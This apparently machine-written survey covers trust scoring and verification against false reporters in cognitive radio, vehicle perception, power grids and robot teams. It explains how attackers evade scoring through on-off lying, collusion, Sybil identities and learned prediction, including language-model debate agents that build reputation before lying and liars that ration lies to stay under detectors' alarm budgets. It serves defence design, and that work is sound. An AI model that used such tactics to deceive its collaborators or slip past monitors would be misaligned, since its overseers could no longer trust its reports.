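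Even with a perfect reference, you can't tell why a radio makes errors by counting them. An honest radio with a detection probability of 0.82 and a false-alarm probability of 0.18 is wrong as often as a good radio that inverts a tenth of its reports. Zhang and colleagues warn that a scheme that fails to separate ability from intent will severely punish honest users with poor reception. They describe one proposal in which radios also report their signal-to-noise ratio, so that the centre can work out how accurate each should be. A liar could abuse this by reporting a weak signal to excuse its errors.

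The centre can at least avoid wasting a poorly placed radio's good reports by keeping separate counts for "busy" and "idle". Suppose a radio behind a hill detects the owner only 30% of the time but has the usual 10% false-alarm probability. If the channel is busy half the time, the radio's reports are right in 60% of rounds, and a single score would weight each one at 0.41. With separate counts, its "busy" reports get a weight of 1.10, because it rarely reports "busy" when the channel is idle, and its "idle" reports get only −0.25.

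### Newcomers and changed identities

A radio that has just joined has no record, so the centre must decide how much to trust it. Biswas and colleagues note the danger of treating newcomers as reliable until they prove otherwise. An attacker can lie until its score is too low to matter, then leave and rejoin under a new identity. If the centre needs three rounds to identify a constant inverter, each new identity gives the attacker three rounds of full influence.

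Starting everyone at the bottom removes that gain but causes honest newcomers to be ignored. The weighted sequential test falls in between. When the best score in the group is 80, a newcomer with a score of 0 has a weight of 0.06, slightly more than a discredited radio's weight of zero. The logarithmic weight for the beta score starts at zero, but three agreements raise it to 1.39, well over half the weight of a proven honest radio. An attacker could reach that weight by reporting honestly for three rounds and then start lying.

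A fixed probation period offers more protection. The centre compares the newcomer's reports with its own decisions but doesn't count them until the period ends. A few rounds expose a radio that always inverts its reports, but it takes about 200 to expose one that inverts a tenth of them. In a network of phones that come and go, many honest users would leave before their probation ended. A short probation followed by a gradually rising weight loses fewer of their reports but lets in some radios that lie occasionally.

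Probation also doesn't stop a Sybil attack, in which one attacker registers many identities. One device that joins nine honest radios under ten names can report correctly until all ten have good records, then outvote the honest radios ten to nine. Signatures don't prevent this if new keys are free, because each false identity can sign its own reports. The centre has to tie each identity to something expensive to replace, such as a licence, a deposit or a key built into the hardware. This also makes a bad record harder to escape, because a radio that can't easily change its name has to earn its score back.

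## Handling reporters that adapt to the scoring

A radio that can't change its identity can still exploit its score. Most scoring schemes treat a radio's record as evidence of a fixed habit, but a radio with access to the scoring rule can choose when to lie. In an on-off attack, the radio reports honestly until its score is high, lies when a false report would benefit it most, and then reports honestly again until it has rebuilt its score.

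### What a good record buys

Suppose the centre uses the beta reputation score and ignores any radio whose score falls below 0.5. Its reference is nearly always right, so an honest report agrees with it 90% of the time and an inverted report 10% of the time. A radio reports honestly for 200 rounds, inverts every report until its score reaches 0.5, and then becomes honest again. On average, this happens:

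| How the centre's memory fades | Score after 200 honest rounds | False reports before the score reaches 0.5 | Honest rounds needed to return to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never fades | 0.90 | 200 | 670 |
| Forgetting factor 0.98 | 0.88 | 34 | 52 |
| Factor 0.96 for agreements, 0.98 for disagreements | 0.80 | 13 | 83 |

If the centre's scoring doesn't forget past reports, each honest round offsets one false report. Forgetting shortens the run of false reports, but it also applies to the record of those reports, so the radio regains trust in 52 rounds and can start lying again.

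Over the long run, the threshold matters more than the memory. A radio that inverts a share f of its reports is right in a fraction 0.9 − 0.8f of rounds, so it can stay above a threshold θ as long as f is below (0.9 − θ) / 0.8. It can invert up to 50% of its reports if the threshold is 0.5, and up to 12.5% if it is 0.8. A higher threshold also excludes more of the honest radios that have poor reception.

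Weighting reports by the score reduces the value of a long run of lies. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the radio's logarithmic weight falls from 2.04 to 1.06 after ten inverted reports. A radio that adapts to the scoring will spread out its lies or save them for a high-stakes round, and only outside evidence can expose such lies.

### Slow gain and fast loss

The last row of the table uses a remedy from *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which gives the beta score two forgetting factors so that good behaviour is forgotten faster than bad. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) states the general condition for computers that pass pieces of video to one another, which is that a given number of bad pieces must lower the sender's trust by more than the same number of good pieces raises it.

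With factors of 0.96 and 0.98, disagreements stay on the record twice as long as agreements, so a radio must be right two thirds of the time to keep its score above 0.5. This reduces the share of reports a radio can invert from 50% to 29%, but the centre also ignores an honest radio that is right only 65% of the time. Keeping one factor of 0.98 and raising the threshold to 0.67 would have nearly the same effect, stopping the run of lies after 16 reports instead of 13.

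*A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2018) compared the three kinds of memory against attackers that were honest for two or three periods for each dishonest one. Equal weighting reacted too slowly, and ordinary forgetting let the attackers regain trust too quickly. An average that rose slowly and fell quickly did best.

*Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) seems to find the opposite about forgetting. In its example, without forgetting, an attacker's score recovered to 0.8045, close to its earlier peak of 0.8165, after only four more tasks. With forgetting, the score recovered more slowly. But the version with forgetting also had a circuit-breaker that tripped at the first false report, which probably explains the slower recovery.

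Strict scoring can also leave the centre with too few reporters. In a simulation in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015), scoring usually helped against on-off attackers. But at an attack rate of 40% it increased both false alarms and missed detections, because the decision then depended on the base station and the few radios it still trusted.

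### Lies that do not lower the score

*Securing Cooperative Spectrum Sensing against Rational SSDF Attack in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes radios that lie only about the channels they want and rebuild their scores by reporting correctly on the others. In the paper's simulation, the attackers lied about two channels out of five. After ten rounds on each channel, such a radio has a beta score of 0.60 if its other reports are all correct, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If each channel were scored separately, the radio would score 0.92 on the three channels it reports correctly and 0.08 on the two it lies about.

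Feng and colleagues therefore score each radio separately on each channel. This exposed the attackers in their study, which never changed their pattern. However, each record builds up more slowly, and a radio can still run an on-off attack within one channel. *AgentReputation* (2026) calls for the same separation among software agents, so that skill at debugging does not count as evidence of reliability in security audits.

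If the centre scores reports against its own decision, a successful lie even improves the liar's score. Suppose, as before, that three of the nine radios know when at least two of the other six reports are wrong, and lie only then. Their lies always decide the vote, and the group is right whenever they tell the truth. The three therefore agree with every decision, while an honest radio agrees with only 87% of them, so the centre gradually gives the liars more weight.

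### Attackers that learn to predict the centre

Real attackers may not hear the honest reports, but they can learn to predict the outcome without them, because the centre has to announce its decisions so that the radios know whether they may transmit. In *When Attackers Meet AI* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), a group of false reporters compared their own readings with these decisions and trained models to imitate the centre, including any defence it used. Once a model was accurate enough, the group sent readings altered just enough to flip the decision the model predicted. At other times the group could pool its readings to correct its sensing errors, which would make its members look more reliable than honest radios working alone.

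The experiment used measurements of real television channels, with the attackers controlling eight of 20 sensors. Luo and colleagues tested eight existing defences, including outlier detection, machine-learning classifiers and trust scores. Their abstract gives a success rate of up to 82%, but the detailed results show that between 71% and 90% of attempted attacks changed the decision. The attackers held back in some rounds, so they disrupted 45% of all rounds against trust scores, the best defence, and up to 80% against the others. Their models took about 500 rounds to settle, or roughly four hours at 30 seconds a round.

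The attackers' position mattered as well as their number. Five attackers among the outdoor sensors disrupted 43% of rounds on average, while five in one indoor group disrupted 17%.

### Limiting influence

The centre can limit the influence of any group of reporters without deciding which of them are lying. Trust scores alone don't do this. If three radios have excellent records and a weight of 2.20 each, while the other six have a weight of 0.85 each, the three outvote the six by 6.6 to 5.1 whenever they agree. Capping every weight at one and a half times the median would reduce the three radios' combined weight to 3.8. But those three may be the best sensors, and then the cap wastes some of their information.

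Luo and colleagues base their limit on decisions instead of weights. They define the influence of a group of sensors as the share of its possible reports that would flip the centre's decision, given what the other sensors reported. If this share exceeds a limit that depends on the group's size, the centre reduces the group's weight. The limit is stricter for sensors whose readings have changed statistically since the centre was set up, whether through an attack or a change in the surroundings.

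Checking every possible group among 20 sensors would mean more than a million groups. Groups of up to four, of which there are 6,195, gave nearly all of the benefit. Added to a defence based on trust scores, the limit had this effect:

| Attackers among 20 sensors | Rounds disrupted without the limit | Rounds disrupted with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 21% | 5% |
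| 6 | 34% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 45% | 9.5% |

The limit makes errors four times as common when nobody attacks, but the extra errors affect only 0.6% of rounds. Against two attackers it prevents errors in 4.7% of rounds, so it prevents more errors than it causes if they are active more than about 11% of the time. It works less well as the only defence. With a standard classifier as the fusion rule, it cut disruption by eight attackers from 85% to 27%, while four earlier defences cut it to between 31% and 38%.

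### Attackers trained by trial and error

An attacker doesn't need to model the centre if it can learn from rewards which reports succeed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attacking Wireless Sensor Networks*, Parras, Hüttenrauch and colleagues (2021) placed one, three or ten attackers among ten honest sensors. The centre kept a beta score for each sensor and banned any whose score fell below 0.5. Attackers earned a reward of 1 whenever the centre declared the channel busy, and no reward after being banned. They could see their own recent reports and whether they had been banned, but not their scores or the centre's rule. In some versions they could also share observations.

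After training, a lone attacker collected about twice the reward of the best simple strategy, such as reporting at random or always reporting the lowest energy. In the best version with three attackers, they shared what they observed and collected two and a half times as much, and the centre banned none of them. When one or three attackers always reported the highest energy, the centre banned them every time, but ten could overpower the defence this way.

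The attackers' effect on the centre's decisions is less clear. With one trained attacker, the centre declared the channel busy in 16% of rounds, up from 8% with no attacker. With three, it did so in 26%, slightly less than the 28% with no attackers. The three had learned to avoid a ban, but these figures don't show that they made the centre declare the channel busy more often. The comparison is also rough, because the figure without attackers varied between 8% and 28% even though the owner was always active 20% of the time. Parras and colleagues found clearer damage with a different defence, which polices how long sensors wait before transmitting. Ten trained attackers cut the honest sensors' traffic by 79% under that defence.

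This kind of learning takes millions of simulated rounds, and attackers must be able to return after a ban. A permanent ban would stop them from learning on the live network, but not from practising on a simulator. Publishing the scoring rule makes a simulator easier to build.

### Colluders that capture a running estimate

Some centres score sensors and combine their readings in one calculation, called iterative filtering. The centre starts with a plain average, then weights each sensor by how close its readings are to that average and computes a new weighted average. It repeats the weighting and averaging until the result settles. The method handles isolated false readings well, since they lose their weight after a few rounds.

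Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues found in *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013, journal version 2015) that colluders can exploit the average that the scoring starts from. In their example, seven honest temperature sensors average 19.9 degrees. Two colluders report about 13 degrees, lowering the first average to 18.45, and a third reports exactly that average. The common rule sets a sensor's weight to one divided by its squared distance from the estimate, so the third colluder, whose distance is almost zero, receives nearly all the weight and the estimate stays at 18.45. The rule can settle on a single sensor's readings even without an attack, as it does in another of their examples, so colluders only need to make it settle on one of their own sensors.

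The weakness comes from giving every sensor equal weight at the start. Rezvani and colleagues estimate each sensor's constant error and noise from the differences between pairs of sensors' readings, taken many times. True values cancel out of these differences, so the calculation doesn't rely on an average that colluders have shifted. The centre gives noisier sensors less weight in its first estimate and then filters as before. In simulations with 20 sensors, the original method settled on a colluder's values after about five steps, while the repaired method took about 29 steps and reached a reasonably accurate result.

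Colluders could still shift the repaired estimate considerably when the centre used a gentler weighting rule. Rezvani and colleagues therefore added a test of each sensor's errors over time. Honest errors come from many small causes, so they should roughly follow a normal distribution, while the errors of a colluder tracking the average do not. The centre removes the sensors that fail and estimates again. The simulated colluders made no attempt to disguise their errors, so it is unknown how well the test works against colluders that add plausible noise.

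### Detecting a change in behaviour

A centre can react faster to a radio that turns dishonest if it gives no credit for a long honest past. In the nine-radio example, it could keep a count for each radio, adding 1 for a disagreement and subtracting 1 for an agreement, and never letting it fall below zero. If it raises an alarm when the count reaches four, it catches a radio that starts inverting every report after about five rounds on average, however long the radio was honest before. An honest radio causes a false alarm about once in 9,200 rounds.

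The count is much slower to catch radios that lie only some of the time. It takes about 20 rounds on average to catch a radio that inverts half its reports at random, 115 for one that inverts a quarter, and 850 for one that inverts a tenth. A radio that knows the rule can also stop lying when its count reaches three to avoid being caught. It could then still lie in almost half of all rounds, but not many times in a row. The count therefore works best alongside a score based on many past rounds, which limits how often a radio can lie overall.

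*Online Malicious Behavior Detection in Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2013) presents a version that needs no reference and doesn't assume a particular rate of lying. It detects changes in how often a radio reports "busy". In the paper's simulation, the channel was busy 30% of the time and sensors were right 80% of the time, so honest radios reported "busy" in 38% of rounds, and radios that always inverted their reports did so in 62%. The method detected an inverter after about 18 rounds, with one false alarm every 180 rounds. Across nine radios, that would mean a false alarm about every 20 rounds. If the channel were busy half the time, inversion would not change the frequency of "busy" reports, so the method would not detect it.

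### Hiding or randomising the rule

Keeping the scoring secret makes it harder for attackers to practice, but it also prevents honest reporters from finding out why they lost influence. The protection is limited, since Luo and colleagues' attackers learned from the decisions alone. In their 2025 paper on reflecting surfaces, Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that attackers can mount the best possible attack without knowing the current fusion rule.

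The centre could instead make its decisions harder to predict, for example by counting five randomly chosen reports out of nine. But this discards information, which raises the error from 0.09% to 0.86% for an honest group and from 8.7% to 22% for a group with three constant inverters. Changing the rule from time to time keeps all the reports and forces attackers to learn again. Parras and colleagues expect this to hinder their attackers, which need many samples, but they didn't test it.

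### Testing a defence before use

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these ideas to debates in which several language models answer the same question and a program combines their answers. The system evaluates each agent's current answer as well as its record, limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, and reduces the weight of agents that have recently behaved suspiciously until they recover. The attackers in the study included some that first built a good reputation and then gave false answers.

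On a set of mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 61.95% of the time under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best competing method. Its lead was almost the same without any attack (7.5 percentage points), so it probably comes more from judging answers better than from resisting attackers.

*RDPP-TD* (2025) measured what colluders gain from a good reputation when workers collect data with their phones. When 40% of the workers were colluders, raising the colluders' reputation from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the quality of the combined data from 0.976 to 0.913.

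Most defences have faced only attackers that followed a script:

| Defence | Attackers in the test | Did the attackers learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each channel (Feng and colleagues) | Always lied about the same two channels | No |
| Slow gain and fast loss (Salimitari and colleagues) | Fixed ratio of honest to dishonest periods | No |
| Change detection (Yao and colleagues) | Switched once from honest to false reports | No |
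| Better starting estimate (Rezvani and colleagues) | One fixed form of collusion | No |
| Influence limit (Luo and colleagues) | Predicted the centre from its decisions | Yes |
| MiniRep (Zhang and colleagues) | Seven types specified in advance | No |

A designer can test a defence before relying on it by training attackers against the complete defence in a simulator of the network, then comparing the resulting errors with those of an honest group of the same size. The attackers' reward should be the harm the designer wants to prevent, since attackers with a different goal may learn to avoid detection without doing much damage. The designer should also repeat the training from several random starting points, because its results vary widely. Even if these attackers fail, a better-trained one might succeed, and any later change to the scoring rule calls for a new test.

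## Checking reports against the physical world

A false reporter can study a scoring rule and adapt to it, but it has much less control over the radio waves, roads or rooms that the reports describe. Verification means checking a report against evidence that the reporter doesn't control. Such evidence can show which side is right even when false reporters outnumber honest ones. Verification usually takes time, energy or equipment, so a designer has to decide what evidence to collect and which reports to check.

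### Trusted sensors

The simplest outside evidence comes from a sensor that the fusion centre owns and protects. This sensor will probably cover only a small area or visit each place only occasionally, so the centre still needs the other nine radios for rounds in which the sensor can't determine the answer.

Suppose a van with an excellent receiver checks one round in twenty. The centre needs three checked rounds to identify a radio that always inverts its reports, which takes about 60 rounds. Identifying a radio that inverts a tenth of its reports takes about 4,000 rounds. These figures hold only if the radios can't predict which rounds the van will check. A radio that can predict them will report correctly in those rounds and send false reports in the others.

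Colluders can escape detection even when they can't predict the checks. Zhang and colleagues' survey of attacks on cognitive radio notes that attackers who share information can imitate the statistics of honest radios, and escape detection even when the centre has some radios it knows to be reliable. In the nine-radio example, three colluders who take a majority of their own readings are wrong about the channel in only 2.8% of rounds, compared with 10% for an honest radio. If they invert their shared conclusion in 7.6% of rounds, each of them is also wrong in 10% of rounds, so checking each radio's error rate can't expose them, however many checks the centre makes.

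The group's error still rises from 0.09% to 1.1%, because all three colluders are wrong in the same rounds. Comparing the radios with one another could expose the colluders.

### Comparing neighbouring radios

Even without a trusted sensor, the centre can compare the readings of neighbouring radios, which should be similar. How similar depends on the distance between them. Engineers commonly model the effect of obstacles as a random loss in decibels, whose correlation between two places falls exponentially with the distance between them. If the loss has standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the difference between two honest readings has standard deviation

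s · √(2(1 − ρ))

The next table assumes that s is 6 decibels and that the correlation falls to 0.37 at 100 metres. It ignores measurement noise, which would make false readings harder to spot.

| Distance between radios | Correlation | Standard deviation of the honest difference | Size of a false 10-decibel increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.90 | 2.6 dB | 3.8 standard deviations |
| 100 m | 0.37 | 6.7 dB | 1.5 standard deviations |
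| 500 m | 0.01 | 8.5 dB | 1.2 standard deviations |

At 10 metres the false reading stands out, but at 100 metres it looks like ordinary variation. A conflict between two neighbours also doesn't show which is wrong, so the centre needs a third radio nearby. If the attacker controls all the radios in one place, their readings can agree perfectly.

Weak signals are a more serious problem. The weakest signal that the 802.22 draft requires radios to detect raises the measured energy by only about 0.04 decibels. A radio that detects the owner but reports only noise therefore changes its reading by far less than the normal difference between honest neighbours' readings. Comparing neighbours' readings works best for strong signals, which a single radio could detect without help.

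### Whether the transmission got through

When a centre declares a channel idle and lets a radio transmit, it can soon check that decision. Althunibat, Denise and Granelli, in *Identification and Punishment Policies for Spectrum Sensing Data Falsification Attackers*, use the outcome to score the radios' reports. If the data reach the base station, the centre concludes that the channel was idle, and if they don't, that the owner was transmitting. As in the simplest scoring scheme, the centre then counts each radio's errors over T rounds and excludes any radio whose count reaches a threshold ζ.

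The best threshold depends on how fast the counts grow. Let λ_H be the chance that an honest radio's count goes up in a given round, and λ_B the same chance for a false reporter. Althunibat and colleagues maximize the difference between the two kinds of radio in their chance of exclusion, which gives

ζ = T · ln[(1 − λ_H) / (1 − λ_B)] / ln[λ_B(1 − λ_H) / (λ_H(1 − λ_B))], rounded up

Suppose five of the nine radios are inverters, so scoring against the majority would favour them. If the channel is busy half the time, the centre declares it idle in half of all rounds. In those rounds an honest radio is wrong 10% of the time and an inverter 90%, so λ_H is 0.05 and λ_B is 0.45. Over 30 rounds the best threshold is six errors. The centre then has a 0.3% chance of excluding a given honest radio and a 0.1% chance of missing a given inverter.

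Gathering this evidence interferes with the owner's signal. With five inverters, 71% of the rounds that the centre declares idle are actually busy. Over 30 rounds, about 11 of the 15 transmissions would collide with the owner's signal before the centre excluded any agent.

Althunibat and colleagues simulated five honest radios alongside varying numbers of radios that sent false reports, up to at least ten. With ten false radios and a suitable threshold, their method excluded all ten and none of the honest ones. Scoring radios by their agreement with the majority decision was more likely to exclude the honest radios than the false ones.

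However, the centre gets this evidence only after declaring a channel idle. If five of the nine radios always report "busy", the centre never lets anyone transmit and never learns that they are lying. A smaller group that lies only when it can change the outcome is equally safe when it falsely reports "busy", because the channel stays closed and no transmission tests the reports. If it falsely reports "idle", the resulting collision exposes the lie. Delivery checks are therefore much better at catching vandals than at catching careful exploiters.

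Althunibat and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that fills this gap with evaluation frames, which are randomly chosen rounds in which the centre allows a transmission regardless of what the radios report. If one round in a hundred is an evaluation frame, a group that always reports "busy" is tested about once every hundred rounds. But the owner suffers interference whenever an evaluation frame falls in a busy round.

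A false reporter may also be able to tamper with the outcome by jamming a scheduled transmission, which would make every correct "idle" report look wrong. In a network without a base station, the centre could have the scheduled radio report whether its data arrived, but that radio may also send false reports. Althunibat and colleagues suggest that the centre or a trusted radio monitor the transmission instead, which is easier than sensing the owner because the scheduled transmitter is already known. They leave open how well the method works against attackers that learn from past outcomes.

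### Cars that compare maps of the road

Cars that share sensor data can use geometry to check one another, because two solid objects can't occupy the same space. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each car combines its own data with that of others to detect objects hidden behind a truck or a building.

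The attacker in the study controls one car and tries to insert a fake object into another car's view or to remove a real one. To insert a fake car, the attacker calculates where its own laser beams would have hit it and alters its data to match. It prepares each change one frame ahead, within the 100 milliseconds that a lidar scan takes, so that the false data arrive on time. When the cars shared raw lidar data or partly processed data, the attacks succeeded in at least 86% of simulated attempts. In a scenario built from recordings of real cars on a test track, a fake car approaching from the side made the victim's driving software stop the car.

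Cars can also share just a list of the objects they have detected. Inserting a fake object is then trivial, but attempts to remove a real one succeeded only 0.3% of the time, because an honest car that had detected the object still listed it.

As a defence, each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and sends the others this map. A laser beam that reaches the road surface shows that nothing stood in its path, so a free area is positive evidence that no object is there. Each car then makes two comparisons:

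- It looks for areas that one map marks as free and another as occupied. It removes these conflicts and merges the maps, but keeps its own map wherever the others disagree with it.
- It compares the merged map with its final list of detected objects. An object in a free area is probably fake, and an occupied area with no object on the list suggests that someone has removed one.

The attacker can avoid conflicts in the first comparison by sending a false map. But to affect the victim's driving, it has to change the victim's list of objects, and that change will conflict with a map of the same area from an honest sender. The whole check takes 92 milliseconds, and each map is only about 10 kilobytes.

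Zhang and colleagues report that the defence detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of about 3%. The 91.5% appears to be a share of successful attacks only. In their detailed results, the defence detects 81% to 84% of all attempts.

The car's own sensors provide most of this protection. A car using only its own map found about 70% of the false objects in its list, including ordinary detection errors, and 24% to 29% of the missing ones. Adding the other cars' maps raised these figures to about 80% and 38% to 43%. Many of the missing objects had been missed through ordinary error and were too far away for any map to cover. An attacker that fills its map with false conflicts can make the other maps less useful, but it can't reduce detection below what the car achieves alone.

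The method fails if no honest car can observe the area in question. In the simulations, honest maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Pedestrians are harder to check than cars because they are small enough for ordinary mapping errors to look like an attack, and the false-positive rate for them was about 14%. A conflict also doesn't show who is lying unless honest cars are in the majority. Still, in the test-track scenarios the defence gave warnings at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang and Mao, 2024) later simulated an attacker that adapts its strategy to road conditions, and concluded that such an attacker could significantly weaken existing defences.

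### False data that fit the model

Comparing readings or maps can only reveal reports that don't fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, show exactly which lies this misses when the measurements follow a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here x is a list of n unknown quantities, z is a list of m meter readings, and e is measurement error. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. In a power grid, the unknowns include the voltage angles at different points, and the readings are power flows.

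The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It computes the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. If the residual is larger than a threshold, at least one meter is probably wrong.

Suppose the attacker adds a list of false values, a, to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some list of errors c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

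(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual hasn't changed. The false readings are exactly what untampered meters would have produced if the true state had been x + c, so no test of the residual can detect them.

For example, if two thermometers in one room read 20.1 and 19.9 degrees, the estimated temperature is their average, 20.0, and each reading is 0.1 degrees from it. If an attacker adds 5 degrees to the first reading, the estimate becomes 22.5 and each reading is 2.6 degrees from it, which is easy to notice. If the attacker adds 5 degrees to both, the estimate becomes 25.0 but each reading is still 0.1 degrees from it, so comparing the readings with the estimate doesn't reveal the attack.

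Protecting one of the two thermometers prevents the attacker from lying undetected. Both measure the same room temperature, so a lie goes undetected only if it shifts both readings by the same amount. The attacker can't change the protected reading, so changing the other one makes the two disagree.

With more unknowns, one protected sensor isn't enough. Suppose two water pipes join, with a meter on each pipe and a third on the combined flow. The two unknowns are the flows in the two pipes, and the first two readings should add up to the third.

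| Meters changed | Pipe 1 | Pipe 2 | Combined | Do the readings fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 16 | Yes |
| Pipe 1 | 13 | 6 | 16 | No |
| Pipe 1 and combined | 13 | 6 | 19 | Yes |
| Pipe 1 and pipe 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 | Yes |

An attacker who controls any two of the meters can change the estimate without being detected. Protecting only the combined meter still allows the lie in the last row. Protecting any two meters determines both unknowns, so any lie can be detected.

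Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls m − n + 1 meters can always find such a lie, whichever meters they are. To rule these lies out, the centre must therefore protect at least n meters, and the protected meters must together determine all n unknowns. If nine sensors measure one quantity, the attacker would need to control all nine, so protecting one would be enough. The largest power grid in the study has 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, so the centre would have to protect at least 299 meters.

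An attacker who can choose which meters to change needs far fewer than the number the theorem guarantees is enough. Liu and colleagues found an undetectable attack that changed only four meters in each of the five test grids. Each unknown affects only the few meters near it, so an attacker can change the readings in one part of the grid consistently and leave the rest alone. To put a chosen error into a particular unknown in the largest grid, an attacker had to change at most 27 meters.

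The attacker must know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. Power companies usually keep this information secret, though Liu and colleagues point out that maps and satellite photographs reveal part of it. They use a linear approximation of power flow and leave more exact models to later work. The principle applies to the earlier checks too. Colluding radios could report the pattern of signal strengths that a real transmitter would produce, and a fake car would go undetected in a place that no honest car can observe.

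### Choosing which rounds to check

When checks take too many resources to run every round, their value depends on which rounds the centre checks. Suppose three of the nine radios are inverters, and the centre can find out the true state of the channel in one round in ten before it acts. Checking rounds at random lowers its error rate from 8.7% to 7.8%. Checking only votes of five to four, which are wrong 21% of the time, lowers it to 6.6%.

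But if the centre checks only close votes, a radio can lie without risk whenever the margin will be wide. Colluders with enough votes to win by a wide margin would never be checked. The centre should therefore save some checks for rounds it picks at random after the reports have arrived.

### A survey in which every check uses up a measurement

*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) calculates how much damage a liar can do when checking reports leaves fewer measurements for useful work. A team of robots has to measure the value of every cell in a grid. Each robot has a limited number of measurements and can use each one to survey a new cell or to repeat a measurement that another robot has reported. The robots exchange maps with their neighbours in a communication network, and one robot may be adding false amounts to its readings.

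In the main experiments, four robots survey 36 cells. Values range from 0 to 100, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 4. Each robot can make 14 measurements. Covering the grid takes nine per robot, which leaves five for checks.

The team averages two measurements of a cell if they agree and drops the cell from the map if they disagree too much. A cell that only one robot has measured keeps that robot's value, so a lie about it enters the final map unchecked.

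Robots use two detectors to judge a neighbour, both based on the difference between its reading and their own:

- The threshold detector raises an alarm if the two readings differ by more than 11.1. Two honest readings do so 5% of the time.
- The running-sum detector looks for smaller errors that persist. It works like the running count of disagreements that can detect a change in a radio's behaviour, but each check adds the size of the difference to the total and subtracts 6.8. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds about 6.4.

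The average difference between honest readings is 4.5, so the running total normally falls back to zero. If a robot always adds 8 to its readings, it triggers the threshold detector in only 29% of checks. But the average difference rises to 8.4, so the running total grows by about 1.6 per check.

Anand and Pappas assume that the lying robot wants to remain inconspicuous, so it can cause at most ε more alarms, on average, than an honest robot would. A lie that nobody checks causes no alarm, so how often the robot can lie depends on q, the probability that a neighbour will check a given record.

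### How often a neighbour will check a record

Suppose that each neighbour picks records to check at random from those its own neighbours have made and nobody has yet checked. If neighbour j makes s_j checks while a record is waiting, and never has more than E_j records to choose from, then

q ≥ 1 − Π (1 − 1/E_j)^s_j, multiplied over all the neighbours j

For example, if a robot has two neighbours that each make five checks and choose from 20 records, q is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A third neighbour would raise this minimum to 54%. The neighbours are less likely to check records made late in the survey, because they have fewer measurements left by then.

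Experiments with honest teams agreed with the bound. In a scripted team that followed these assumptions, neighbours checked 35% of the records of the robot with the fewest neighbours, above the average lower bound of 19%. In a team of robots controlled by a language model, they checked 72%, above a bound of 41%. The language-model robots made more checks than the scripted ones, without instructions about how many to make.

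### Why rare, large lies do the most damage

If nobody checks a lie, the map contains the full error. If a neighbour checks it and the difference is too small to raise an alarm, averaging cuts the error in half. If the check raises an alarm, the team drops the cell and the error disappears.

The liar therefore has to consider how much damage it does for each extra alarm it can expect to cause. The table gives this ratio for the experiment's settings, measuring damage as the total error added to the map.

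| Chance that a record receives a check | Damage per extra alarm: lies of 100 | Damage per extra alarm: very small lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 189 | 61 |
| 0.60 | 68 | 28 |
| 0.72 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.89 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 11 |

Below a checking probability of about 0.89, the worst liar reports honestly most of the time and occasionally tells the largest lie it can. An alarm counts the same against the liar however large the lie was, so a liar that risks one should make the error as large as possible. A medium-sized lie is a bad choice. For example, at a checking probability of 0.35, a lie of 20 would almost certainly raise an alarm if checked, and it does only about 35 units of damage per extra alarm.

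Above 0.89, large lies rarely go undetected, and the liar does better with many small errors that look like noise. The running-sum detector can add up the evidence from these errors, but the threshold detector can't because it judges each difference separately.

In the range where large lies are best, Anand and Pappas's bound on the total damage is approximately

damage ≤ ε · V · (1 − q) / (0.95 · q) + 6.6 · R₂

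V is the range of possible values, 100 in this case, and q is the lowest checking probability of any record. If every record has at least a 50% chance of being checked and the liar can get away with one extra alarm, the first term is about 105, roughly one full-range error.

The second term covers the R₂ cells that the liar measures after another robot has reported them. The liar knows the earlier value, so it can report a number that differs from it by 6.8 without triggering either detector, which shifts the average by 3.4. The bound allows up to 6.6 per cell. A team could prevent this by hiding the first reading until the second robot has submitted its own.

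The derivation assumes that at most one other robot measures each of the liar's cells, and that a lie's size doesn't affect its chance of being checked. A team that deliberately checked surprising values would violate the second assumption and could do better than the bound suggests.

### Damage in the experiments

Anand and Pappas tested the bound with a scripted liar that estimated its chance of being checked and used that estimate to ration its large lies. They ran ten surveys for each combination of alarm budget and team type. Against the language-model team, the liar caused more alarms than its budget allowed, partly because two neighbours sometimes checked the same lie. The last column therefore gives the bound calculated from the number of extra alarms the liar actually caused.

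| Extra alarms allowed | Scripted team: damage | Scripted team: bound | Language-model team: damage | Language-model team: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 84 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 122 | 59 | 55 |
| 1 | 118 | 216 | 65 | 118 |
| 2 | 278 | 582 | 99 | 279 |

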